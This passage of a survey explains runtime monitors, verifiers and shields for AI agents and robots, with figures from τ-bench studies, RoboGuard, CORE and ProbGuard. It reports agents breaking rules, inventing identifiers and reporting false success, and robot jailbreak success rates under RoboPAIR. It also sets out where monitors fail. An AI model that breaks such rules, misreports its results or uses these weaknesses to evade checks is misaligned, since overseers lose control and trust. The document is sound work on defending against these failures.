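The first objection is that the 93.7% comes from a round trip, in which a finished policy is translated into English and back. Someone had already made all the decisions, so the model only had to preserve them. Real requirements are incomplete. Vatsa and colleagues cite a survey of 228 companies in which incomplete or hidden requirements were the most common problem. If the shop has never decided whether the limit applies per day, even a better model can't find the right answer, because there isn't one. The shop's past decisions are an uncertain guide, since they may reflect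 habit or mistakes that it now wants to correct.

A model that rarely guesses wrong could also make its remaining errors harder to catch. A manager who has approved two hundred correct translations will probably not read the next one closely. If the same model writes the rules, the invariants and the reviewer's questions, a single misunderstanding can appear in all three.

Better models have already begun to remove translation errors and will probably remove most of them. They will also find many of the open questions, but answering those questions means deciding how the shop wants to treat its customers and how much money it is prepared to risk. The shop could delegate that decision to a model too, but the monitor would then guarantee only that the agent follows the refund policy the model chose.

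## What blocking an action does to the task

A monitor with the right rules can still leave a customer without a refund, because denying a bad action doesn't complete the task. The agent still has to find a permitted way to finish. One study found that agents almost never manage this, while others found that blocking made agents finish more tasks. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the experiments checked actions and counted success.

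### Safe and unsafe success

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, record two things about each task. Rᵢ is 1 if the agent completes task i correctly and 0 otherwise. Vᵢ is 1 if the agent breaks at least one rule along the way and 0 otherwise. For n tasks, this gives three rates:

success rate: SR = (1/n) Σ Rᵢ

safe success rate: SSR = (1/n) Σ Rᵢ(1 − Vᵢ)

unsafe success rate: USR = SR − SSR

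Suppose the shop gives its agent 100 refund tasks without a monitor, with these results:

| | Agent breaks no rule | Agent breaks a rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent completes the task | 50 | 20 |
| Agent fails the task | 20 | 10 |

The success rate is 70%, the safe success rate 50% and the unsafe success rate 20%. In the 20 unsafe successes, the agent paid the right customer the right amount but skipped the identity check. In the 10 unsafe failures, it paid the wrong customer.

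Now the shop adds a monitor that blocks every violation and nothing else, so it intervenes in 30 runs. If the agent gives up each time, the success rate falls 20 points to 50%, while the safe success rate stays at 50%. The only successes lost are ones that involved a violation, which the shop didn't want. If the agent instead recovers and finishes the task in 12 of the 30 runs, both rates are 62%.

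Real monitors also raise false alarms. If this one wrongly blocks ten of the 50 clean runs and the agent recovers in only four of them, the safe success rate is

SSR = (50 + 12 − 6) / 100 = 56%

A monitor that makes no mistakes can't lower the safe success rate, because it does nothing in runs without a violation. Any drop in that rate must come from false alarms or from side effects such as delays.

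### The verifier tax

Sah and colleagues measured these rates on τ-bench's 165 airline and retail tasks, using two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in three designs. In the first, the model's tool calls run immediately. In the second, called Triad, the same model also plans each step and then verifies the proposed call. The third, Triad-Safety, adds the company's rules to the verifier's prompt. The model can try again after a rejection, but after three in one turn, the last proposed call runs anyway. With three runs per task, the experiment covered 2,970 episodes.

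| Model and tasks | No verifier: SR | No verifier: SSR | Triad-Safety: SR | Triad-Safety: SSR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The verifier intercepted up to 94.1% of the calls that broke a rule, but the agents safely completed fewer than 5% of tasks in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, design and task type. With the extra planning and checking, the agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, an overhead the researchers call the verifier tax.

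Safe success in this study was already close to zero without a verifier and was no lower with one in any setting, so the table doesn't show that blocking ruins tasks, although people often cite the study as evidence of that. Safe success was low mainly because agents supplied invented identifiers where the rules required verified ones. GPT-OSS-20B did this in 93.7% of its retail episodes, which is hard to reconcile with an interception rate of 94.1% unless the verifier failed to recognise most invented identifiers as violations. The verifier's prompt probably contributed, since it included an instruction to approve every call that looks up a customer.

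Agents also recovered from blocks more often than the headline figures suggest. Sah and colleagues define the recovery rate as the share of episodes with at least one intervention that end in success. It was 21% for GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks under Triad-Safety. The near-zero figure covers safety rejections in retail, and for GPT-OSS-20B it is based on three cases. The agents failed most tasks with or without a block. Across both designs with a verifier, 18.7% of episodes with a rejection but no tool error succeeded, compared with 21.3% of episodes with neither.

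The method for counting violations may also be very strict. The paper presents one airline episode with GPT-OSS-20B and Triad-Safety as a good example of recovery. The verifier rejects a forbidden refund, and the agent explains the rule and transfers the customer to a person. Yet the results list no safe successes for that combination. Either the episode comes from outside the main experiment, or the audit program counted something as a violation that the researchers did not.

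### When a block completes the task

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) reports that simple checks can raise the success rate. The paper uses the airline tasks of τ²-bench, where some tools carry out any well-formed request, even if the airline's rules forbid it. If the agent cancels a booking that doesn't qualify for cancellation, the tool returns no error and the agent may report success. With GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, 78% of failures left the database in a wrong state without any tool returning an error.

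The researchers added four gates, short programs that read the airline's database before a call can change it. One checks whether a booking qualifies for cancellation, and another stops changes to the number of passengers. When a gate rejects a call, it returns a reason, and the agent can try something else. The success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and repeating the test with new random seeds and three times as many runs produced almost the same gain. The share of tasks that the agent completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. With GPT-5.2, the success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but nobody has repeated that test, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points.

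The gates help partly because the benchmark counts a run as successful if the database is correct at the end. When a customer asks for a forbidden cancellation, the correct database still contains the booking, so a gate that blocks the cancellation completes most of the task even if the agent achieves nothing more. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation, but this doesn't affect the gate because it looks up the booking. Agents with gates succeeded in all 16 runs of this task, and agents without them succeeded in at most one.

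Nearly all of the gain came from the cancellation gate, which blocked 161 actions, all correctly. The gate for baggage rules reliably enforced a badly written rule, and 40 of its 42 blocks were wrong. The gates did not improve results on retail tasks, where the tools already reject many forbidden calls. In one airline task, the same gate blocked the agent repeatedly, and the agent failed all five attempts.

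Reddy and colleagues let the call go through if a gate crashes. This avoids needless blocks, but a bug in the gate can then remove the protection. A shop that wants a guarantee would have to deny the call instead, and some customers would wait for refunds because of a programming error.

### Refusing when unsure

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) measures how much an agent loses when a check refuses every action it can't confirm. An action can succeed, fail cleanly or fail silently. In a clean failure, nothing happens and the agent learns that the action failed. In a silent failure, the action has the wrong effect and nothing signals an error. Applicability is the share of actions that the check admits and that turn out correct. Safety is one minus the share of silent failures among the admitted actions. A check that refuses everything is perfectly safe but has an applicability of zero.

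An agent may read a code file, decide to replace lines 40 to 52, and send the edit after someone else has added a line near the top. In one of Althoubi's experiments, a shift of one line made such edits silently corrupt 99.1% of files. An edit that quotes the code it replaces is safer, because a program can compare the quotation with the current file.

Althoubi's tool, Robust-Apply, refuses an edit if the quoted code has no close match or more than one plausible match. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials. But when the files had changed, it correctly applied only 51% of single edits, compared with 98% for a looser matching method. The looser method failed silently on 2.3% of these single edits, and on 39% of edits that changed more than one place in the file.

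A refused edit does little harm if the agent reads the file again and sends a corrected version, but if the agent gets stuck, the whole task fails. Althoubi treats refusals as recoverable, but the experiments test commands and edits in isolation, so they don't measure how often agents recover. The checks establish only that an edit will go where the agent intended, so an edit that is a bad idea can still pass.

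### Why the results differ

Kamath and colleagues, who built Agent-C, provide the most useful comparison because they also used τ-bench and tested several kinds of check. Their measure of usefulness is the share of tasks the agent completes without breaking a rule. For GPT-5, Agent-C raised this share from 66.1% to 70.6%. The changes were much larger for open models.

| Study | Type of check | Model and tasks | Without check | With check |
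| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sah and colleagues | language model with a prompt | GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| Kamath and colleagues | language model as judge | Qwen3-32B, retail | 25.5% | 9.6% |
| Kamath and colleagues | Agent-C | Qwen3-32B, retail | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Kamath and colleagues | Agent-C | Qwen3-8B, retail | 11.3% | 42.1% |
| Kamath and colleagues | Agent-C | GPT-5, all tasks | 66.1% | 70.6% |
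| Reddy and colleagues | programs that read the database | GPT-4o-mini, airline | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Reddy and colleagues | programs that read the database | GPT-5.2, airline | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The rows for Reddy and colleagues give the overall success rate, and the others give the safe success rate.

Sah and colleagues acknowledge that they used weak models, but that alone can't explain why the agents in their verifier tax study hardly ever succeeded safely. Qwen3-8B is smaller than either of the models they tested, and its safe success rate almost quadrupled under Agent-C. Stronger models do seem to recover better, however. On the tasks where Reddy and colleagues' gates intervened, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1% with GPT-4o-mini and from 33.3% to 66.7% with GPT-5.2.

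The type of check seems to matter more. With Qwen3-32B, using a language model as judge cut safe success by more than half, while Agent-C doubled it. Xiao and colleagues found the same contrast between a judge and a formal monitor when they tested ContrAgent. A judge that is given only the conversation can reject a legitimate call or accept an invented identifier, whereas a program that queries the shop's records can check whether the identifier exists and whether the order belongs to that customer.

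Giving the agent information after a block also helps, though the measured effect is modest. *LEANGUARD* (2026) compares a bare denial with one that includes feedback, using five models. Agents met the missing requirement and repeated the call successfully in 9.1% of cases with feedback and 5.5% without it. Overall task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9% with feedback, a difference that could be due to chance. Recovery rates were low partly because some of the denied calls probably had no permitted version. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) reports that guidance after a block helps some models much more than others. One of the models it tested already finished nearly every task with blocking alone.

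Agent-C goes beyond explaining a refusal by having the model generate another call. Even when Qwen3-8B had to rewrite the whole call after each rejection, its safe success rate on retail tasks was 36.5%.

The simulated customers may account for some of the remaining difference. Sah and colleagues used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to play the customer, whereas Kamath and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5. An agent that has to verify the customer's identity can recover from a block only if the customer answers its questions. No experiment has varied all of these factors separately, so their relative importance is uncertain.

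### Permitted steps into a dead end

Even a capable agent with good feedback can't recover if no permitted action leads to the goal. Schneider proved that a blocking monitor can enforce only safety properties, so it can't make the agent finish. It can at most keep a permitted route open, and a monitor that compares each call with the rules may not do even that.

Suppose the shop adds a rule that a refund must go out within an hour after the agent accepts a returned item. A $350 refund also needs approval, and staff may take a day to answer. The monitor lets the agent accept the item, because that breaks neither rule, but then denies the refund because there is no approval. An hour later the shop has missed its deadline, and blocking further calls could not have prevented it.

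The mistake was accepting the item too early. To catch it, the monitor would need a transition model, which describes how each action and each staff response can change the state. Agent-C's check doesn't include one. It tests whether some continuation of the run could satisfy the rules, and a continuation in which staff approve immediately would count, so the check would probably allow the early acceptance too.

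### Computing which states are safe to enter

Shield synthesis finds such traps before the agent starts. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) introduced it for agents that learn by trial and error. The method treats the task as a game in which the agent chooses an action and its surroundings respond with any outcome the transition model allows. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a state as safe if the agent has a strategy that avoids violations forever, whatever the surroundings do. These are called winning states.

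The calculation starts with W₀, the set of all states in which nobody has broken a rule yet. It then removes states step by step:

Wₖ₊₁ = {s ∈ Wₖ : some action in s leads only to states in Wₖ}

With finitely many states, the set eventually stops shrinking, and the states left in it are the winning ones. The shield permits an action only if every possible outcome is a winning state. For the $350 return, the states before payment are:

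| Approved | Item accepted | Can the agent still obey both rules? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| no | no | yes, by asking for approval and waiting |
| yes | no | yes, by waiting, or by accepting the item and paying |
| yes | yes | yes, by paying now |
| no | yes | no, because paying breaks one rule and waiting may break the other |

The first step of the calculation removes the last state, although nobody has broken a rule in it. The other three remain because each has an action that leads only to states still in the set. The shield therefore forbids the agent from accepting the item before staff have approved the refund, but still lets it ask for approval so that it can continue the task.

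*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) defines the most permissive shield as the one that allows the largest set of actions in every state. This shield blocks an action only if some possible outcome lies outside the winning states, and a shield doesn't have to be stricter than that.

Without the deadline rule, however, the fourth state would count as winning, because an agent that waits forever breaks no rules. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) similarly proves that a shield that permits only halting passes its safety test from any start that isn't already unsafe. The paper calls this shield "safe and useless" and searches for one that forbids less. Designers who want a task done must add a progress requirement to the game, either a deadline or a goal that the agent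 must be able to reach.

Blocking actions also can't guarantee that an agent meets a deadline. Once staff have approved the refund and the agent has accepted the item, the only safe course is to pay within the hour. To guarantee that, the shield would have to make the payment itself.

If the system is already in an unsafe state, for example because a power line is overloaded, a monitor that permits only actions with a safe result may block every step of a multi-step repair. *SiLR* (2026) addresses this by allowing some actions that leave the system unsafe but make acceptable progress towards recovery.

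### What a shield has to know

A shield needs a list of states, the possible outcomes of every action, and a reliable way to tell which state the system is in. A language model doesn't supply this explicit state by itself. An example in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* leads to a game with 602 states, which is easy to solve. But each additional yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, so 20 facts can give about a million. For continuous quantities, such as speed or temperature, designers divide the range into a grid. According to *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024), making this grid finer quickly becomes infeasible. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) speeds up the calculation by splitting the problem into parts, but still lists scaling as a need.

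The shop could avoid much of this growth by computing one small shield for a single return and reusing it for every customer. This works as long as the returns don't affect each other, but a limit on total refunds across the shop would make them do so.

An inaccurate transition model is probably the bigger danger. If the shop's developers assume that staff always answer within half an hour, the calculation will classify the early acceptance as safe. The customer's refund will then be late even if every later step follows the shield.

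*MENTOR* (2026) applies the game approach to language-model agents. It follows the agent's calls through a game and marks some as unsafe and others as progress towards the goal. It can send this advice to the agent as text or prevent the model from generating the tokens of an unsafe call. Tools often return ordinary text, so MENTOR uses a language model to turn their results into labels the game can use. If that model mislabels a result, the shield will base an otherwise correct decision on the wrong state. Small open models may also fail to follow the written advice.

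*Soteria* (2026) tries to verify a plan before giving it to the agent. The agent sees the plan as a flowchart that shrinks to the remaining steps as results arrive. A separate monitor blocks calls that would break a rule, and after a block the agent still has the flowchart to show it what to do next. Verification is sometimes incomplete. The monitor then still keeps the run within the rules, but the plan may not complete the task.

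### Replanning and the state of the evidence

Dantas and colleagues list verified replanning among the field's open problems. In their search, which ended in May 2026, they found no system that responds to a violation by generating a compliant version of the next part of a plan. Agent-C comes closest, but it replaces only single calls.

Agents might cope badly with blocks because a model's training may contain few histories in which an action was blocked. The model may therefore make more mistakes after a block, and each mistake leads to an even less familiar situation. A standard result on imitation learning shows how these mistakes could add up. If a model makes an error with probability ε at each of T steps, the expected number of errors is of order Tε when the errors stay independent, but can reach order T²ε when they compound. With ε = 0.01 and T = 20, these expressions are 0.2 and 4.

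The idea is untested, and Sah and colleagues' data give it mixed support. Success was only slightly lower after a rejection alone, and fewer than 5% of rejections were followed by another in the same turn. But episodes with both a rejection and a tool error succeeded only 7.7% of the time, so problems may well compound when there are several.

Dantas and colleagues rated the evidence for nine main claims from their 38 studies using GRADE, a system from medical research. Each claim starts at "High" and loses a level for each of four problems it has: weaknesses in the studies, conflicting results, narrow test conditions and too little data. Seven claims ended at "Very Low", meaning the reported figure is likely to differ substantially from what more and larger studies would find. The two rated "Moderate" were that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a large safety benchmark and that models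 usually write syntactically valid temporal formulas.

These ratings are generous in one respect, because GRADE normally starts observational studies at "Low". The review is also incomplete. When the researchers repeated their search in September, they found ten eligible studies that the original search had missed.

The review rates the certainty of the verifier tax claim "Very Low" because the claim rests on one study of one benchmark. But the review words the claim as "Enforcement reduces SSR", which Sah and colleagues' table contradicts, and readers can't learn this from a low certainty rating. The review also gives a "Very Low" rating to the claim that run-time enforcement achieves 100% conformance. That rating is less informative, because conformance follows from the monitor's design if its assumptions hold. Larger experiments would be more useful for measuring how many tasks agents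 still complete than for confirming conformance.

For future benchmarks, Dantas and colleagues propose reporting three numbers: the share of the required safety rules that the system can express, the safe success rate, and the delay that checking adds. One system would count as better than another only if it is at least as good on all three and better on at least one. None of the 38 studies reports these numbers consistently enough for such a comparison.

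## When the state is uncertain: robots and probabilistic bounds

A shop's software can look up whether staff have approved a refund, but a robot has to estimate from cameras and other sensors whether somebody is standing behind a door. Software agents face the same problem whenever a classifier decides that a file is confidential or that a message is a threat. In both cases, the monitor can apply its rule correctly to an estimate that is wrong. If engineers know how large the errors can be, they can add a safety margin. For other errors, such as a person the camera misses, they can at best bound the probability of a violation.

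### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers had to contain controllers they couldn't verify long before language models steered robots. One established solution is the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to test complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and to upgrade controllers while a system was running. It has three parts:

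- A high-performance controller does the work, but nobody has verified it.
- A safe controller is simple enough to verify. As *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) notes, its safety may come at the cost of performance.
- A decision module switches to the safe controller when the complex one is about to cause danger.

The system has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still prevent an accident. Engineers therefore calculate a recovery region, the set of states from which the safe controller can keep the system out of danger. This region resembles the winning states of a shield, but the safe controller can also issue commands of its own. It can apply a robot's brakes, while a monitor that only refuses commands can just stop the robot from accelerating.

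Suppose a delivery robot with a top speed of 2 m/s drives towards a wall. Its safe controller brakes at a = 1 m/s², so from speed v it needs v²/2a to stop, which is 2 metres at top speed. The decision module runs every half second, and the robot can travel another metre in that time. The module therefore lets the complex controller continue only if the wall is at least 3 metres away. The robot then stops in time, whatever the complex controller does.

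Suppose the distance sensor reads half a metre too much. When the wall is 2.5 metres away, the sensor reports 3 metres and the module lets the robot continue. Half a second later, the wall is 1.5 metres away. The safe controller brakes, but the robot hits the wall at 1 metre per second. The measurement error alone causes the collision, since the rule and the calculation behind it are correct.

If engineers know that the sensor is never off by more than half a metre, they can raise the limit to 3.5 metres and restore the guarantee. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) describes versions of Simplex that similarly compensate for errors in the model of the physical system. But no margin helps if the sensor fails to detect a glass wall at all.

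### From the Safety Chip to RoboGuard

Language-model robots use a similar division, in which a model plans and a simpler component decides whether the robot may follow the plan. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) presented an early version. A person writes rules in English, a language model translates them into temporal logic, and an expert checks the formulas. An automaton built from the formulas then checks each action before the robot takes it.

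In one example, the robot has to go to the toilet, but it must enter the bedroom before the living room and the living room before the bathroom. The planning model first proposes walking straight to the bathroom. The automaton rejects this, and a language model generates an explanation of why. The planning model then proposes going to the living room. After the automaton rejects that too, the planning model receives a second explanation and finds the permitted route through the bedroom.

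Yang and colleagues tested the system on 20 simulated household tasks with five rules each, and on a real robot. They report that it strictly obeyed the rules. This is expected if, as they assume, the system has perfect information about which propositions are true and what each action will do. In the simulated home, it got the positions and states of objects directly from the simulator.

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) introduces RoboGuard, which also writes the detailed rules while the robot works. The designer supplies only general rules, such as not harming anyone. The robot builds a map of regions and objects, and a separate language model combines the map with the general rules to write temporal formulas about particular places and things. This model never receives the user's request, so a malicious user cannot use the request to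 make it drop a rule.

RoboGuard joins the formulas into one specification, φ_safe, and runs the proposed plan through an automaton for φ_safe. If the plan satisfies φ_safe, the robot may carry it out. Otherwise RoboGuard discards the plan and falls back on φ_safe alone. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard's output satisfies φ_safe whatever the plan was. They don't prove that φ_safe contains the right rules.

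The tests of RoboGuard covered seven kinds of harmful request, including blocking an emergency exit and knocking a shelf onto someone. GPT-4o served as both the planner and the model that writes the rules. RoboPAIR is an automated method for writing prompts that get past a robot's safety training.

| Attack | Harmful plans without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
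| Request inside a deceptive template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR with access to RoboGuard's rules and the map | not tested | 5.2% |

RoboGuard also allowed all the safe tasks. The remaining failures came from missing or wrong rules, for example when the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. In one set of environments, attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time when the model reasoned step by step before writing the rules and 12.8% of the time when it didn't, although the theorem held in both cases.

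Ravichandran and colleagues generated the maps for these simulated tests, so the results measure errors in writing rules, not in perception. On a real robot that built its own map, RoboGuard blocked all 35 harmful requests. This is encouraging, but 35 requests are too few to reveal a rare error. In one of these tests, a user told the robot to find a person and run into them. The map initially contained no people, so RoboGuard wrote no rule about them and let the robot explore. Once a person appeared on the map, RoboGuard wrote a rule and stopped the plan, but it would not have protected a person the robot never detected.

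SafeGate, the guard described in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026), responds to a command in one of three ways. It authorises the task with a set of conditions to monitor, rejects the task if it cannot prevent a hazard, or refers the command to a person if critical information is missing. The referral helps only if SafeGate detects the gap.

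### Turning camera images into limits on motion

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presents CORE, a successor to RoboGuard by largely the same team. CORE works without a map or a list of specific rules. It uses a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to identify what is dangerous in the current scene. If it detects a wet-floor sign, for example, it can mark the area around the sign as unsafe.

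A second model finds the corresponding pixels, and a depth camera projects them onto a grid of the floor. For each cell, CORE counts how many observations were safe and how many unsafe. The cell counts as safe if

safe observations / all observations ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold that the designer chooses. From this grid CORE calculates h, the distance from the robot to the edge of the safe area, which is negative outside it.

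A control barrier function then limits how fast h may shrink. In its simplest form, the condition is

dh/dt ≥ −αh

If α is 1 per second, a robot 2 metres from the edge may approach it at up to 2 metres per second, but at half a metre the limit is half a metre per second. The robot slows as it gets closer and never crosses the edge. CORE chooses the permitted command closest to the planner's.

This argument holds only if the description of how the robot moves is accurate and CORE detects an unsafe area before the robot enters it. Ravichandran and colleagues therefore guarantee that the robot stays safe with probability at least 1 − δ, rather than with certainty, and they base this bound on how often the vision system detects hazards.

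Repeated images help less than one might expect, because their errors can share a cause. Suppose the system detects a wet-floor sign in 90% of images. If its errors were independent, the chance of missing the sign in five images in a row would be 1 in 100,000. But if glare hides the sign in the first image, it will probably hide it in the next four too, so the chance of missing it all five times could be close to 1 in 10.

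CORE's analysis sets aside part of the permitted risk for scenes in which the model never detects the hazard. For the remaining scenes, it uses deliberately low detection rates. The guarantee covers the share of safe crossings over many environments, so it doesn't ensure safety in any particular hallway. In experiments, CORE prevented unsafe plans nearly five times as often as methods that did not reason about context.

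### What a proof assumes about the physics

The safe controller in a Simplex system needs a proof, and proofs about moving objects are difficult because software decisions interact with continuous motion, a combination researchers call a hybrid system. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 propose proofs to KeYmaera X, a program that checks every step. After each failure, GPT-5 wrote a summary of the lessons from that attempt and tried again.

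The evaluation used five hard cases, including a train with air brakes and the cooling system of a nuclear plant, which had taken an expert three days to prove by hand. KeYmaera X's existing automation solved none of them. GPT-5 solved two when it received the full history of failed attempts, and all five when it wrote summaries. Each case had a budget of eight runs and $24. In a second experiment, the system also had to work out which control decisions are safe, and it succeeded in four of the five cases. Developers can use such a result as a run-time monitor.

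GPT-5 does not have to be trustworthy, because KeYmaera X would reject a wrong proof. The equations do have to be right, as one of the cases shows. A forest department must keep prey x and predators y above minimum levels, and it can add animals only at unpredictable times. Between those times, the populations follow

x′ = ax − bxy and y′ = dxy − gy

Both rates of change are zero when x = g/d and y = a/b. If the department tops up both populations to these levels, they stay there until its next opportunity, however long that takes. The proof assumes that these levels are at or above the minimums and that neither population starts above its level.

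The strategy also needs an exact count. If the department misses some of the prey, it will add too many, and it has no way to remove them. The populations will then rise and fall around the balance point, and may drop below a minimum set close to it. A drought that changes the prey's growth rate a would move the balance point itself. In both cases the proof is still valid, but its assumptions no longer hold for the forest.

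### Learning how runs go wrong

AgentSpec's rules stopped every hazardous robot task in its tests, but rules of this kind respond only when a violation is imminent. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict violations earlier. It records runs of an agent, reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as "stove on" and "agent in kitchen", and counts how often one situation follows another. These counts give a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each transition. In one of the paper's chains, the agent turned the stove on in 31 of the 184 steps (16.85%) that began with the stove off and the agent in the kitchen.

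Suppose the rule is that the agent must not leave a lit stove alone for more than ten minutes. In a simplified chain, an agent beside the lit stove has a 50% chance of turning it off, which ends the task safely, a 30% chance of staying, and a 20% chance of leaving. Once away, it has an 80% chance of returning in time and a 20% chance of breaking the rule. If k is the probability that the run ends safely from the kitchen and w is the same probability from outside, then

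k = 0.5 + 0.3k + 0.2w

w = 0.8k

The solution is k ≈ 0.93 and w ≈ 0.74. A monitor that intervenes when the value falls below 0.9 does nothing while the agent is in the kitchen and intervenes as soon as the agent leaves, before the agent has broken the rule.

The researchers tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a self-driving system that contains no language model, in seven scenarios that end in a collision or a traffic violation. They also measured false alarms on safe drives.

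| Intervene if the probability of staying safe is below | Longest warning | Shortest warning | False alarms on safe drives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 15.84 seconds | 0.01 seconds | 0% |
| 0.5 | 23.02 seconds | 0.01 seconds | 75% |
| 0.7 | 38.66 seconds | 0.77 seconds | 100% |

ProbGuard's often-cited 38.66-second warning comes from a setting that also raised an alarm on every safe drive, so its alarms did not distinguish unsafe drives from safe ones. At the setting without false alarms, the warning time in the same scenario was 12.57 seconds, which is still useful. In two other scenarios, it was less than half a second.

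The household tests did use a language model, GPT-4o-mini. Without a monitor, it behaved unsafely in 40.63% of runs and completed 59.38% of tasks. When ProbGuard added a warning to the prompt, unsafe behaviour fell to 14.07% and completion to 47.74%. Stopping the agent at the same threshold instead cut unsafe behaviour to 2.60%, but completion fell to 10.42%. The warning is therefore the better compromise, but the model can ignore it.

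Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also prove that with enough recorded runs, the estimated probability is close to the true one:

P(|estimate − truth| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

For an error ε of 0.1 and 95% confidence, ProbGuard reports that the driving chains need between 185 and 1,016 runs. The household chains need between 530 and about 100,000 for a stronger version of the guarantee. The experiments used 30 runs per scenario or task, so the theorem doesn't certify the probabilities that ProbGuard used. Even with enough data, an error of 0.1 could turn a true probability of 0.95 into an estimate of 0.85 and trigger a needless intervention.

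The theorem also assumes that the next step depends only on the current state. An agent that left the kitchen to answer the door will probably return sooner than one that went to carry in groceries. If the state records only "away from kitchen", ProbGuard estimates the same risk for both, and collecting more runs won't change that.

### Contracts between layers

A robot needs several kinds of check, and each can fail. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose connecting these checks with contracts. As in ContrAgent, a contract has an assumption and a guarantee, but here the guarantee holds only with a certain probability. Each layer's guarantee serves as the next layer's assumption.

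In their example, a caregiver tells a robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18, check on the residents and bring water if needed, without disturbing anyone's rest.

1. The user layer checks the plan before the robot observes anything. It guarantees that the plan follows the caregiver's instructions and visits only authorised rooms.
2. The operational layer assumes such a plan and uses sensors to decide whether current conditions are ones for which the robot is certified. It blocks Room 15, where a medical procedure is under way, and sets a speed limit in a dim corridor.
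3. The functional layer assumes those conditions and controls the robot's motion. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor and limits the force of its arm.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that a safe design needs at least these three stages, because the information it needs becomes available at different times. For example, checking the plan can't reveal who will step into the corridor. They also point out that the Safety Chip and RoboGuard use information about the surroundings to restrict the robot's actions, but not to decide whether it should be operating there.

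Let U, O and F be the events that the user, operational and functional layers' guarantees hold. The probability that U and O both hold is P(U) · P(O | U), where P(O | U) is the probability of O in runs where U holds. Applying the same rule again gives the bound for the whole system:

P(U and O and F) = P(U) · P(O | U) · P(F | U and O)

With the paper's illustrative values, this is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857. The formula doesn't require the layers to be independent, because each factor is conditional on the earlier layers.

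Designers may know only how often each layer succeeds on its own, say 95%, 90% and 92%. The failure rates are then 5%, 10% and 8%, which add up to 23%. The system therefore fails in at most 23% of runs and is safe in at least 77%. It reaches the 23% limit when no two layers fail in the same run. Multiplying the three success rates gives 78.7%, but that figure is justified only if the layers are independent.

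The paper also presents a bound that adds back the runs in which two layers fail together. This bound is wrong because it counts a run as safe when all three layers fail. In the paper's own example, the lower bound is 0.830, but the exact formula gives 0.826 with the same inputs.

### A hundred steps at 99.9%

The chain rule also applies to the steps of a long run. If each step is safe with probability 99.9%, given that all earlier steps were safe, the probability that a hundred steps are all safe is

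0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905

For a thousand steps, it is 37%, so a rate that sounds excellent for one action can be poor for a robot that works all day.

The calculation needs each step to have a 99.9% chance of being safe given that all earlier steps were safe, which follows if the steps are independent. If 99.9% is only the overall rate at each step, the chance that a hundred-step run is safe can be anywhere from 90%, if every failure happens in a different run, to 99.9%, if the same few runs contain all the failures. When failures cluster in this way, a run is more likely to be safe than the product would indicate.

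Clustering has the opposite effect when several checks guard against the same danger. Two detectors that each miss 1% of people will both miss the same person once in 10,000 times if their errors are independent, but up to once in 100 if they fail on the same images. Two checks that use the same language model may well fail together.

### Putting a probability on a partial run

*Policies on Paths* extends this way of thinking to office agents. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, whose subtitle supplies that shorter name, define a policy as a function

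π(A, P, s, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

A is the agent's identity, P is the run so far, s is the proposed next action, and Σ contains facts shared by all the company's agents. The output is the probability that the action would violate the policy. The shop's identity rule fits this form and always returns 0 or 1. A policy against leaks could return a value in between. If the agent has read data at level 3 on a sensitivity scale of 5 and proposes emailing someone outside the company, one of the paper's example policies would return 3/5.

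The monitor combines the policies' outputs into a single score:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

The company then sets a risk budget, a limit on the expected number of violations across all its agents. Kaptein and colleagues want the agents to complete as much useful work as possible within that budget.

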